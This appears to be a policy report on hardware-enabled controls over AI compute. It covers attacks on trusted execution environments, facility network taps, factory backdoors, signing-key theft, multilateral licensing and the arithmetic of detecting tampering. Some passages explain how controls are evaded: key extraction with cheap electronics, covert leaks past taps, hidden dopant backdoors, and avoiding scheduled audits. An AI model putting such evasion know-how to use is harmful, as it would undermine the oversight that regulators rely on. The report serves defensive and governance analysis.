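- **Products:** The attack reads keys from Intel and AMD processors, including AMD's newer protection against this type of observation. It can then use those keys to defeat Nvidia's protection, although the device itself sits between the main processor and its memory, as SecurityWeek explains.
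- **Result:** The researchers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With these keys, an attacker can run AI workloads outside the TEE.
- **Reply:** Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

The other two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest TEEs use, so owners who had moved to newer memory were safe from the known attacks for only a few weeks.

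The attacker must control the kernel, which protects a cloud customer's data from a technician who has only a few minutes with the server. This requirement doesn't hinder the server's owner, who installs the operating system. If each server holds eight accelerators and the attack takes three minutes per server, an owner could attack the 125 servers that hold 1,000 accelerators in a little over six hours, compared with 19 years for a seal that takes a week per chip to defeat. Shutting down and opening the servers would probably add days rather than years. A later inspection might also find nothing, because an attacker who has copied the keys can remove the device.

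When Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt data, the same data in the same place in memory always has the same encrypted form. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key. Because the weakness is in the encryption method, it is much harder to fix than an ordinary programming error.

Software attacks on TEEs are also common. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated AMD's protection against altered data in 2023, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the lowest level of their built-in code, that let malicious versions load. Such attacks spread as easily as other software attacks, but manufacturers can often patch the flaws, and a regulator can refuse attestations from unpatched machines. Neither remedy helps against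 TEE.fail, because the researchers took keys from fully updated machines.

Even an unbroken TEE leaves gaps. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, Gloria Z (2026) points out that an attestation usually covers one program's starting state. If the signed record omits a setting that changes the program's behaviour, the operator can change that setting without invalidating the signature. An attestation also covers only its own protected area. The operator could run a second area on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first area would contain no sign of it.

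Gloria Z calculates that if 1% of a 10,000-accelerator data centre went unaccounted for, it could take about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. At realistic chip speeds, the same 1% would need almost eight years to reach the 10²⁵ cap in the earlier example. Unaccounted-for accelerators therefore matter much more when the limit is low.

### What it means to put physical attack out of scope

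Ansari notes that confidential-computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, and Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia does not claim to withstand them. This is reasonable for a company whose customers rent servers. Gloria Z explains that manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to keep out people with privileged software access, such as system administrators. The data centre's cameras and locked cages deter employees from touching the machines.

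Under this exclusion, the manufacturer does not promise protection against physical attacks, so it has no obligation to fix the weakness, and a fully updated machine may still be open to attack. The assurance also does not cover an owner who attacks their own chips. A valid attestation from such an owner's building shows what ran there only if somebody else controls access to the servers. Gloria Z describes extracting keys in this way as "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting.

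Petrie and Aarne thought that TEEs might be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack them. Six months later, TEE.fail showed that an attack needs only a few trusted employees, $1,000 of electronics and a free weekend. The argument is now much weaker for a company that owns its servers, but it still holds reasonably well for one that rents them from an honest cloud provider.

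Some proposals do not address tampering. July 2026 work on hardware that throttles AI computation, for example, assumes that nobody can alter the chip. Such work can show how a limit would affect training, but its results apply only if another mechanism protects the chip.

### Guarding the building

If owners can break the chips, a regulator can instead try to control what enters and leaves the place where they run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes such a system for rival states. One state, the prover, owns the data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants to check what it runs there. Strictly speaking, this is not a hardware-gated control, because it reveals violations without stopping a chip. It does the following:

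1. Engineers divide the data centre into units of, for example, a few hundred accelerators. Each unit can communicate with the outside only through a few monitored cables.
2. A simple device on each cable, known as a network tap, computes hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data.
3. The hashes travel down an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal. The prover keeps the original data and checks that the tap sent only correct hashes.
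4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to put the matching data into a small isolated computing facility on the same site.
5. At least three separate computers there, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides must investigate, since the cause may be a false claim or a technical fault. Exact repetition requires the prover to record details such as the software versions, the type of chip and how many requests the model processed together.

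The parties do not need a chip that they both trust. Each brings a computer of its own, and mutual inspection covers only parts with no digital logic, such as the splitters, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya sorts the rest of the site by how far the parties can trust it:

- Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling, the people who enter and any unusual radio or sound signals.
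- Inspectors occasionally check random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals.
- Neither side ever trusts a chip that it did not make itself, even after inspecting it.

The system could consist mostly of mass-produced parts. Cankaya expects it to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Deployment should take weeks or months, compared with years for a new chip. Nobody has yet assembled the system, so these figures are targets. The unsolved problems Cankaya lists include how to install the taps securely, how to power them and whether passive splitters work at the speed of the fastest links.

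The prover's best way to cheat would be to get information past the taps, for example by sending signals through the power lines. Cankaya considers it far more practical to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model of 6.9 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about three and a half years, but sending out a 500-word answer from a model already inside would take less than half a minute. Limiting leaks therefore suits a ban on secret training better than a ban on certain uses of a model. Cankaya leaves open how much covert use a given leak would allow.

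Posting guards at declared data centres doesn't reveal undeclared ones, and a state that decides to break the agreement openly can expel the guards. The accelerators would then run freely, since they don't need a licence to operate. Cankaya's draft accepts this risk because it deals only with covert adversaries. An agreement meant to keep working after its members stop cooperating would also need security blocks or a tamper-responsive enclosure.

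### Backdoors from the factory

The attacks discussed so far all begin after the chip leaves the factory. Backdoors are flaws planted before then, and Ansari ranks them as the more serious threat from states. Security blocks provide little protection against them, because a factory that can alter one block can alter all 10,000 with no extra work per chip.

Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the plans. This should reveal added or missing circuits, but it might miss the kind of backdoor that Cankaya describes. In that case, researchers changed only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts electricity, without adding components or altering the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope, so inspecting more chips might not help.

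Arms-control experts have faced a similar problem for three decades in trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to check nuclear warheads. Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Designers can make a backdoor harder to use even if they can't rule it out. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor small and its design open, buying three from different manufacturers, and acting only on an answer that at least two of them give. A state would then have to compromise two suppliers. The accelerator does not need the same precautions, because the guarantee processors check it from outside. Gloria Z, who considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with TEEs, notes that open designs for security chips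 already exist and some have gone into products such as Chromebooks. However, an open design does not prove that the factory followed it.

Facility-level verification avoids much of the problem by letting each party use its own chips for the checks. The parties still need confidence in the splitters and the guards, but these are easier to examine than a processor with billions of transistors.

Few adversaries can insert a backdoor. According to Ansari, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips as of 2023, so a state needs influence over one of them, a chip designer or a packaging plant. A state that only imports accelerators is more exposed to backdoors than able to insert them.

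### The evidence by adversary

The table below assumes that the adversary owns the chips and has physical access to them. "Demonstrated" means researchers have done it with real hardware. "Argued" means published reasoning supports the claim but nobody has tested the complete design. "Unknown" means neither tests nor reasoning give an answer. TEE failures count as demonstrated for all three classes of adversary because academic researchers achieved them at a cost that any of the three could afford.

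| Design | Commercial | Non-state | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's TEEs | Demonstrated to fail | Demonstrated to fail | Demonstrated to fail |
| Embedded off-switches | Argued to hold | Argued to hold, though protection against voltage disturbances is untested | Unknown, mainly because of factory backdoors |
| flexHEG, tamper-evident | Argued to hold if inspectors visit | Unknown, because inspectors may have no access | Argued to hold against covert tampering on a large scale; argued to fail against open tampering |
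| flexHEG, tamper-responsive | Argued to hold | Unknown until an enclosure fits AI servers | Argued to fail on single devices; unknown for thousands |
| Facility-level verification | Argued to hold | Unknown, because the group may hide its site | Argued to hold against covert cheating; argued to fail if the state expels the guards |

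## Administrators, insiders and key holders

Every hardware-gated design accepts commands from somebody. An embedded off-switch accepts a signed licence, a guarantee processor installs signed updates, and the guards at a data centre admit anyone on an approved list. An administrative adversary can misuse this authority in four ways:

- **Sign:** approve a licence or a firmware version that breaks the rule.
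- **Exempt:** record accelerators as broken, sold or outside the rule's scope.
- **Update:** replace a working check with a weaker one that carries a valid signature.
- **Decline to look:** leave an alarm or a suspicious record uninvestigated.

Attack-potential scores are of little use for assessing insiders, because people who already hold authority over a device can misuse it with almost no effort, however well the chip resists attack. A regulator learns more by asking how many people would have to cooperate in the abuse, how many devices one decision could affect, who else would see a record of that decision, and how quickly others could withdraw the authority. The answers differ for an operator's administrator, an employee of a developer or chipmaker, and the body that issues licences.

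### The operator's administrator

A system administrator installs software, assigns jobs to machines and keeps the inventory. The main protection against a dishonest administrator is a trusted execution environment (TEE). If a compute counter runs inside a TEE, the administrator can switch it off but cannot use ordinary software access to change its total or forge its signature. An administrator who can also open the server can copy the cryptographic keys, as TEE.fail showed, so an operator should give the passwords and the physical keys to the server cages to different people. This stops one dishonest administrator, but not an employer who tells both people to cooperate.

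A TEE also does not protect records kept outside it, such as the inventory of accelerators. If an administrator leaves 50 of 10,000 accelerators off the inventory, the counters on the other 9,950 will still give correct totals.

Nvidia's location software has the same gap. TRT World describes a program that customers install themselves, which uses the chips' confidential-computing functions to run a timed location check with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned it as an optional update, but late in 2026, Eastland reports, the company said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. Their administrators still decide which machines to install it on. To notice a missing machine, an auditor would have to compare the software's reports with a list the customer does not control, such as the manufacturer's delivery records.

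The Chip Security Act would let a company give a sworn statement in place of an audit or a location check, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement is only as reliable as the person who signs it, although the threat of prosecution gives that person a reason to be honest. MIT Technology Review considers location signals from the chips the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

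### Employees of developers and chipmakers

An employee of the chipmaker can affect far more devices than an operator's administrator can, because one false firmware update can reach every chip. The usual defence is separation of duties. One engineer writes the code, another reviews it and a third releases it. The signing key stays in a device that works only after two authorised people log in. The device also records every signature. If the regulator receives a copy of each record immediately, employees cannot later delete the evidence.

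These measures work well against one dishonest employee who tries to use the key alone, but less well against an engineer who hides a flaw in thousands of lines of legitimate code. If the reviewer misses the flaw, the company will sign the code through its normal process and the log will show nothing unusual. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver with a valid signature that weakened its mining limiter. An AI developer faces the same problem when an engineer who maintains its compute records can change how the software counts a job.

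Separation of duties also assumes that the company wants its controls to work. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by the Business Times, describes a control that failed to stop deliveries. Nvidia says that by summer 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on a list of firms it would not do business with. But shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed within the next eight months. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance.

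Taiwanese authorities have also charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling the company's systems into China. The charges don't establish guilt, and Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Still, a block list has no effect unless something stops the orders. A regulator who relies on one should find out whether a match halts a shipment automatically, who can override the halt, and whether anyone outside the sales department is told.

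### Stolen signing keys

Anyone who steals a signing key gains its holder's authority. Two well-documented thefts show how this can happen at large, experienced companies, although neither involved an AI enforcement mechanism.

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and had started leaking it online. The leaked files included two expired certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Security researchers soon found malicious programs signed with these certificates. The expiry dates gave little protection because Microsoft had made an exception for some older certificates, so Windows could still accept their signatures.

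Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its cards. The stolen certificates alone were not enough to remove it, because Windows used them to verify drivers, while the chip verified its firmware with a different key. Using separate keys for separate purposes limits the damage when a company loses one.

In a more serious case, Microsoft disclosed in July 2023 that a China-based group it calls Storm-0558 had used a stolen key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The group reached email accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft had meant the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the forged tokens work for organisations' accounts too.

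The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained it. The US State Department, one of the victims, had discovered the intrusion by examining its own logs.

A licensing authority could publish a record of every licence it signs. If a chip then presented a valid licence missing from the record, a regulator would know that someone had stolen or misused the key. This check works only for chips that report their licences, so a smuggled chip in a shielded room could run on forged ones for years without anyone noticing.

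Replacing a stolen key may also be impossible. In Petrie's main off-switch design, the chip's circuits contain the authority's public key, so the authority cannot change the key on chips already sold unless the designers included a spare. The random number in each licence request does not stop a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can sign a new licence for any number.

### The arithmetic of shared signing

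Shared signing reduces the harm from one stolen key or one corrupt official. Suppose five people or organisations each hold a key, and chips accept a licence only if at least three of them have signed it. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each holder, the chance of compromising at least three is

*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086*

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five.

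This result depends on the holders being independent. If each still has a 10% chance of being compromised, but part of that risk comes from a single event that affects all five at once, the failure rate rises quickly.

| Chance of an event that compromises all five | Chance that the three-of-five rule fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 2% chance of a failure shared across the keys nearly triples the risk. If all of the risk is shared, using five keys is no safer than using one.

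Separate key holders can still share the same risks. Five employees of one company may all sign because their manager tells them to. Five organisations may store their keys in the same model of signing device, so that one flaw exposes them all. If three of five signatures are enough, a government with legal power over three holders can order them to sign, even if they are honest, and forbid them to reveal the order. An assessor should therefore count independent employers, suppliers and governments as well as keys.

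Sharing the key also gives more people the power to block a legitimate licence. An authority with the only key can issue a licence alone, but under a three-of-five rule it needs two other holders to agree, and any three holders can block it. The table below compares thresholds, assuming each holder has an independent 10% chance of being compromised and an independent 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable.

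| Signatures required out of five | Compromised holders can approve | Refusals or absences can block |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

If refusals were only accidental, a three-of-five rule would be more dependable than a single outside key holder who was missing 10% of the time. But holders may also refuse for political reasons. If each holder independently had a 60% chance of opposing a disputed licence, the three-of-five rule would block it 68% of the time. In practice, their refusals would probably not be independent, since allies tend to vote together.

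A regulator has to decide whether a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal is worse for each type of request, and can set different approval thresholds accordingly. A high threshold may be reasonable for a licence to run an unusually large training job, where a wrongful refusal causes delay and financial loss. Refusing an urgent firmware repair, however, leaves every chip exposed to a known flaw.

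### The authority as the adversary

A chip's foreign owner may see the authority that holds the keys as the adversary. An American official might regard a remote off-switch as protection against smuggling, while a Chinese company might regard it as a way for a rival government to shut down its data centre, and both would be right. Better tamper resistance makes the company's problem worse, because the switch becomes harder for the owner to remove.

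Ansari calls the objection to remote disablement political rather than technical and says better engineering alone cannot resolve it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often cited as a model for AI verification, operates with its members' consent and cannot switch off their nuclear facilities remotely.

China officially raised concerns in 2025 about tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. US lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July the White House called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls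 for location checks and claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

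Nvidia denied the claim, saying its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposed adding such features in future, stating that Nvidia's graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

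Neither statement gives a buyer a way to check the chip. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, and the Chinese government wants domestic chipmakers to succeed, so each had a reason besides security for its position. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Beijing was reluctant to buy the more powerful H200 as China's own chip industry gained momentum, so that reluctance is weak evidence that Chinese officials had found, or even feared, a backdoor.

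Later events support the claim about tracking more than the claim about shutdown. Nvidia has since built its location software, although customers have to install it. Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the bill's location requirements. Infobae reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Neither the software nor Foster's account shows that the H20 contained a hidden off-switch.

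The bill covers only locating chips, not disabling them. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. A foreign buyer deciding whether to accept a location check therefore has good reason to ask what Congress might add later.

### Proposals for multilateral approval

One answer is to give the chip's owner, or the owner's government, a share of the authority. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on an early version of the flexHEG design, suggested that several parties jointly sign the firmware that enforces the rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a range of possible rule-makers, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They also keep the tamper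 response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible arrangement in which each of a small group of major states, the approvers, would have to sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Requiring unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at its own chips, such as one that slows an accelerator model used mainly in that country. But it also allows the approver most willing to accept a risk to block any rule against it.

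A voting system would make decisions easier, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules. Otherwise, the other members could vote together to force a leading AI state to share its technology. Some states might accept that risk if they were unsure which of them would lead in AI.

Aarne and Petrie also want each firmware version to expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners cannot avoid new rules by keeping old software. But if the approvers failed to agree on a replacement, every device would lock down. A state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from these controls could refuse to sign the replacement and so disable everyone else's chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

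That creates another opening for abuse if one signature, or only a few, can extend a version. An approver could publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly extend the old version and use it in its own data centres. The devices there could not tell that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies, each with a weakness:

- The system could require more signatures for an extension. But with three approvers and a majority rule, two could withhold their signatures to extract concessions from the third.
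- Devices could attest which version they run. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Each approver's key could sit in a protected device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

Operating licences need a different rule, because the main fear is that one government will withhold its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough. This would give owners strong protection against a hostile authority, since no state could disable a foreign owner's chips unless all the others also refused. But it would also make the control much easier to evade. As the one-signature row of the earlier table shows, if five holders each have a 10% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 41% chance of finding one who will sign.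 A state that wanted to help a smuggler could also issue the licence itself.

Limiting the authority's power could help where sharing it does not. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips always allow some computation, such as work on small clusters or on models that the approvers have already declared safe. They expect this minimum to be hard to build into early versions. A location lock would also give the authority less discretion than individual licences, because the authority could exclude a region but not single out one owner's chips within it. The lock would do little to protect owners in an excluded region.

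The approvers also have to trust the design of the mechanism that checks their signatures. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for backdoors, but they can miss a flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the critical parts together and justify each choice to one another, so that an unexplained choice would stand out.

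If states cannot cooperate so closely, each bloc might design the enclosures that protect the other's accelerators, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because the bloc that designed it could plant a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Another option is to use the hardware only for verification, not enforcement. The chip's owner would know what each check reveals and could refuse it, and no authority would gain a new power to stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, because members could respond immediately if they caught another cheating. Verification alone would do less against an owner willing to break the rules openly.

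No one has tested shared control of AI training in practice. Ansari rates it speculative, finds no prototype, and lists unsolved questions about how to manage the keys, who should hold them and what happens when a holder does not answer. If Congress passed Foster's licensing bill before engineers had settled these questions, the simplest system to build would have a single authority holding the keys, which is the arrangement foreign owners have most reason to reject.

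## The probability of detecting tampering

Whether a covert adversary cheats depends partly on the chance of being caught. The earlier example of a forbidden training run used an assumed value for that chance, but a regulator has to work it out from how many devices inspectors check, how well each check works and how many devices the adversary must alter.

### What a detection claim has to specify

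Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation of a stated size within a stated time. It depends on the sensitivity of their checks, which is the chance that a check on an altered device reveals the alteration. The false alarm rate is the chance that a check reports tampering when there was none, and the higher it is, the weaker an alarm is as evidence of tampering.

A claim that inspections "catch 90% of tampering" omits the amount of tampering, the time allowed to detect it and the error rates of the check. A complete claim would be that if a company alters at least 100 of its 10,000 accelerators, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding at least one within a month, using a check that catches every altered chip and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its goals for nuclear material in a similar form.

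The amount of tampering that matters depends on the rule. In the hypothetical cluster, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations takes 290 days on 1,000 altered accelerators, but ten altered devices might be enough to join two declared runs into one. The time allowed for detection depends on how long the violation takes and whether it leaves lasting traces. Greater sensitivity usually causes more false alarms. For example, an inspector who reports every scratch on a casing will miss fewer altered chips but accuse more honest owners.

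### Sampling chips at random

Suppose a company has *N* chips and has altered *m* of them. Inspectors pick *n* chips at random and use a check with sensitivity *s*. Any particular altered chip has a chance of *n/N* of being in the sample, so inspectors catch it with probability *s × n/N* and miss it with probability *1 − s × n/N*. The company escapes only if they miss all *m* altered chips, so the detection probability is

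*P ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^m*

The result is approximate because picking one altered chip makes the others slightly less likely to be in the sample. The error is small in the examples here. Solving for *n* gives the number of checks that inspectors need:

*n ≈ (N/s) × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/m)]*

The table applies this to 10,000 chips and a 90% detection probability.

| Altered chips | Checks needed if *s* = 1 | Checks needed if *s* = 0.5 |
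|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 46 |
| 100 | 228 | 456 |
| 10 | 2,057 | 4,114 |
| 1 | 9,000 | Impossible: checking every chip gives only 50% |

The number of checks that inspectors need depends mostly on the fraction of chips that the company alters. If the fleet grew to a million chips and the company altered 1% of them, about 230 checks would still be enough. If it altered only 100 of the million, inspectors would need about 22,800.

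The formula also assumes that inspectors miss altered chips independently of one another. That is reasonable if they miss half of them because of blurred photographs or fatigue. But a sensitivity of 0.5 could also mean that the attacker's method has an even chance of leaving no visible trace. In that case inspectors can see the alteration on every chip or on none, so the detection probability never exceeds 50%, even if they check all 10,000. An attacker who can buy the same seals and practise on them is likely to cause this second kind of failure.

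Random selection matters as much as the number of checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which allows random visits but does not require them. A company that knows the date of a visit can move altered chips off the site beforehand. To prevent this, inspectors could arrive and then choose serial numbers from the manufacturer's delivery records, counting any chip the company cannot show them as a failed check. Honest companies that discard broken chips would fail some of these checks too. If 5% of accelerators break in a year, about 11 of a sample of 228 would be missing, so companies would have to keep their broken chips.

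### How long inspectors have

A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, whether the company uses 1,000 chips for 290 days or 10,000 chips for 29. Suppose inspectors check one random chip every day. If the company has altered *m* chips, each check has a chance of *m/N* of landing on one, and the run lasts 290,000/*m* days. The expected number of checks that land on altered chips is therefore

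*(m/N) × (290,000/m) = 290,000/N = 29*

The *m* cancels out, so the company gains nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Even with a sensitivity of 0.1, inspectors would have about a 94% chance of catching the company before the run ended, and about a 50% chance of catching it before the run was a quarter complete.

This works because a run at the cap needs a lot of computation. The same inspections are weak against violations that need only a few altered devices. If ten altered accelerators secretly joined two halves of the cluster for 29 days, 29 perfect checks would have less than a 3% chance of finding any of them.

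Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed sampling chips for evidence of what they had computed. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The operator would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and test whether the declared runs could have produced them. Regulators would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the inspections.

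Under this scheme, every chip in a forbidden run carries evidence, even if nobody has altered it. If ten devices secretly linked two runs, inspectors could in principle find the mismatch on any of the 10,000 chips, because the weights would reflect training that neither declared record contains. Saved snapshots also let inspectors catch a run after it has finished. However, the company could alter the firmware to save false snapshots or none. It would have to do this on every chip in the run, so *m* would be large, but inspectors would still need a sensitive check for altered firmware.

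### False alarms

If a check wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, 228 checks of an entirely honest company have a 90% chance of producing at least one false alarm:

*1 − 0.99²²⁸ ≈ 0.90*

The chance of a false alarm at an honest company happens to equal the chance that the same inspections would catch a company that had altered 100 chips. Treating any alarm as proof of cheating would therefore mean convicting honest companies about as often as dishonest ones.

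With 100 altered chips, inspectors should expect about 2.3 genuine alarms and 2.3 false ones. With ten altered chips, they need 2,057 checks, which produce about two genuine alarms and 21 false ones. A company caught with one altered chip could then plausibly claim that the alarm was probably false. This reduces the penalty it can expect, so the inspections deter less than their detection probability suggests.

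The usual remedy is to test every flagged chip a second time. Suppose both tests have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Together they wrongly flag one sound chip in 10,000 and catch 81% of altered ones. Inspectors would have to start with 281 chips instead of 228, but the chance of accusing an honest company would fall from 90% to under 3%. The errors will not be independent if inspectors repeat the first test, because a casing that warped in the heat will look suspicious both times. A better second test would examine something else, such as the chip's firmware or an X-ray image of its circuits.

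### Random checks of network traffic

Inspectors can also sample computations, as flexHEG's guarantee processor does when it repeats some of an accelerator's calculations. If the operator has misdescribed 1% of the recorded steps, 230 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one. If it has misdescribed 0.1%, about 2,300 checks give the same chance. A computer can do this many checks in a day without anyone visiting the site, so small violations are much less expensive to find this way than through physical inspections.

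The operator must commit to its record before it learns which parts the checker will repeat. The hashes in Cankaya's facility design serve this purpose.

Chips may round the same calculation differently, which can cause false alarms. Ignoring small differences would reduce these alarms, but an operator may then be able to hide small changes among them. Without that tolerance, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks would produce a false alarm about every four days at 2,300 checks a day.

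Repeating declared calculations also cannot show that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists as an open research problem how to prove, from the data that accelerators exchanged, that the cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed.

### Combining several layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for states that use thousands of AI chips for several months at a time. They describe the layers as "largely independent" and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

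| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed or logged traces of a chip's activity | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, including flexHEG | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
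| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to verify |

If the layers are independent, a violator escapes only by escaping each of them. With detection probabilities *p₁* to *p₆*, the combined probability is

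*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₆)*

Six layers that each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88% chance. Layering is attractive mainly because several mediocre mechanisms could detect violations as well as one excellent mechanism that nobody knows how to build. Baker and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their layers, so the 30% is only an illustration.

As with shared signing keys, the calculation fails if one event can defeat several layers. Suppose the violator has a 50% chance of finding a way round all six at once, and each layer still has a 30% chance overall of detecting the tampering. The combined probability of detection then falls from 88% to 50%, and adding a seventh or eighth layer with the same vulnerability would hardly raise it.

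Some of the proposed layers share vulnerabilities. A state with tight control over its scientists can silence whistleblowers and also coach the people whom inspectors interview. The taps and the analog sensors may both send their data to the same trusted computers, in which case an attacker who compromises those computers defeats both. A secret data centre has no taps or sensors. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and suggest supporting it with inspections, supplier records and satellite images.

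The technical layers are also not yet developed enough to support these calculations. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been peer reviewed. The layers that depend on people are available sooner, but their detection probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

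False alarms accumulate across layers too. If each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, six independent layers have a 26% chance of at least one. A regulator could require alarms from two layers before accusing anyone. The table shows the effect of this rule if each layer also has a 50% chance of detecting a real violation.

| Rule for accusing | Violator accused | Honest state accused |
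|---|---|---|
| At least one layer raises an alarm | 98% | 26% |
| At least two layers raise an alarm | 89% | 3% |

Requiring two alarms loses some detection but makes an accusation much more credible. A single alarm could still trigger an inspection.

### How sensitive real checks are

All these results depend on how sensitive the checks are, and the evidence on that is poor. The best-known tests of tamper-evident seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which tried to open commercial seals and close them again without leaving traces that a normal inspection would find. The team defeated most of the designs it studied, often within minutes and with simple tools. Johnston also argued that inspectors do much better when they know which attacks to look for.

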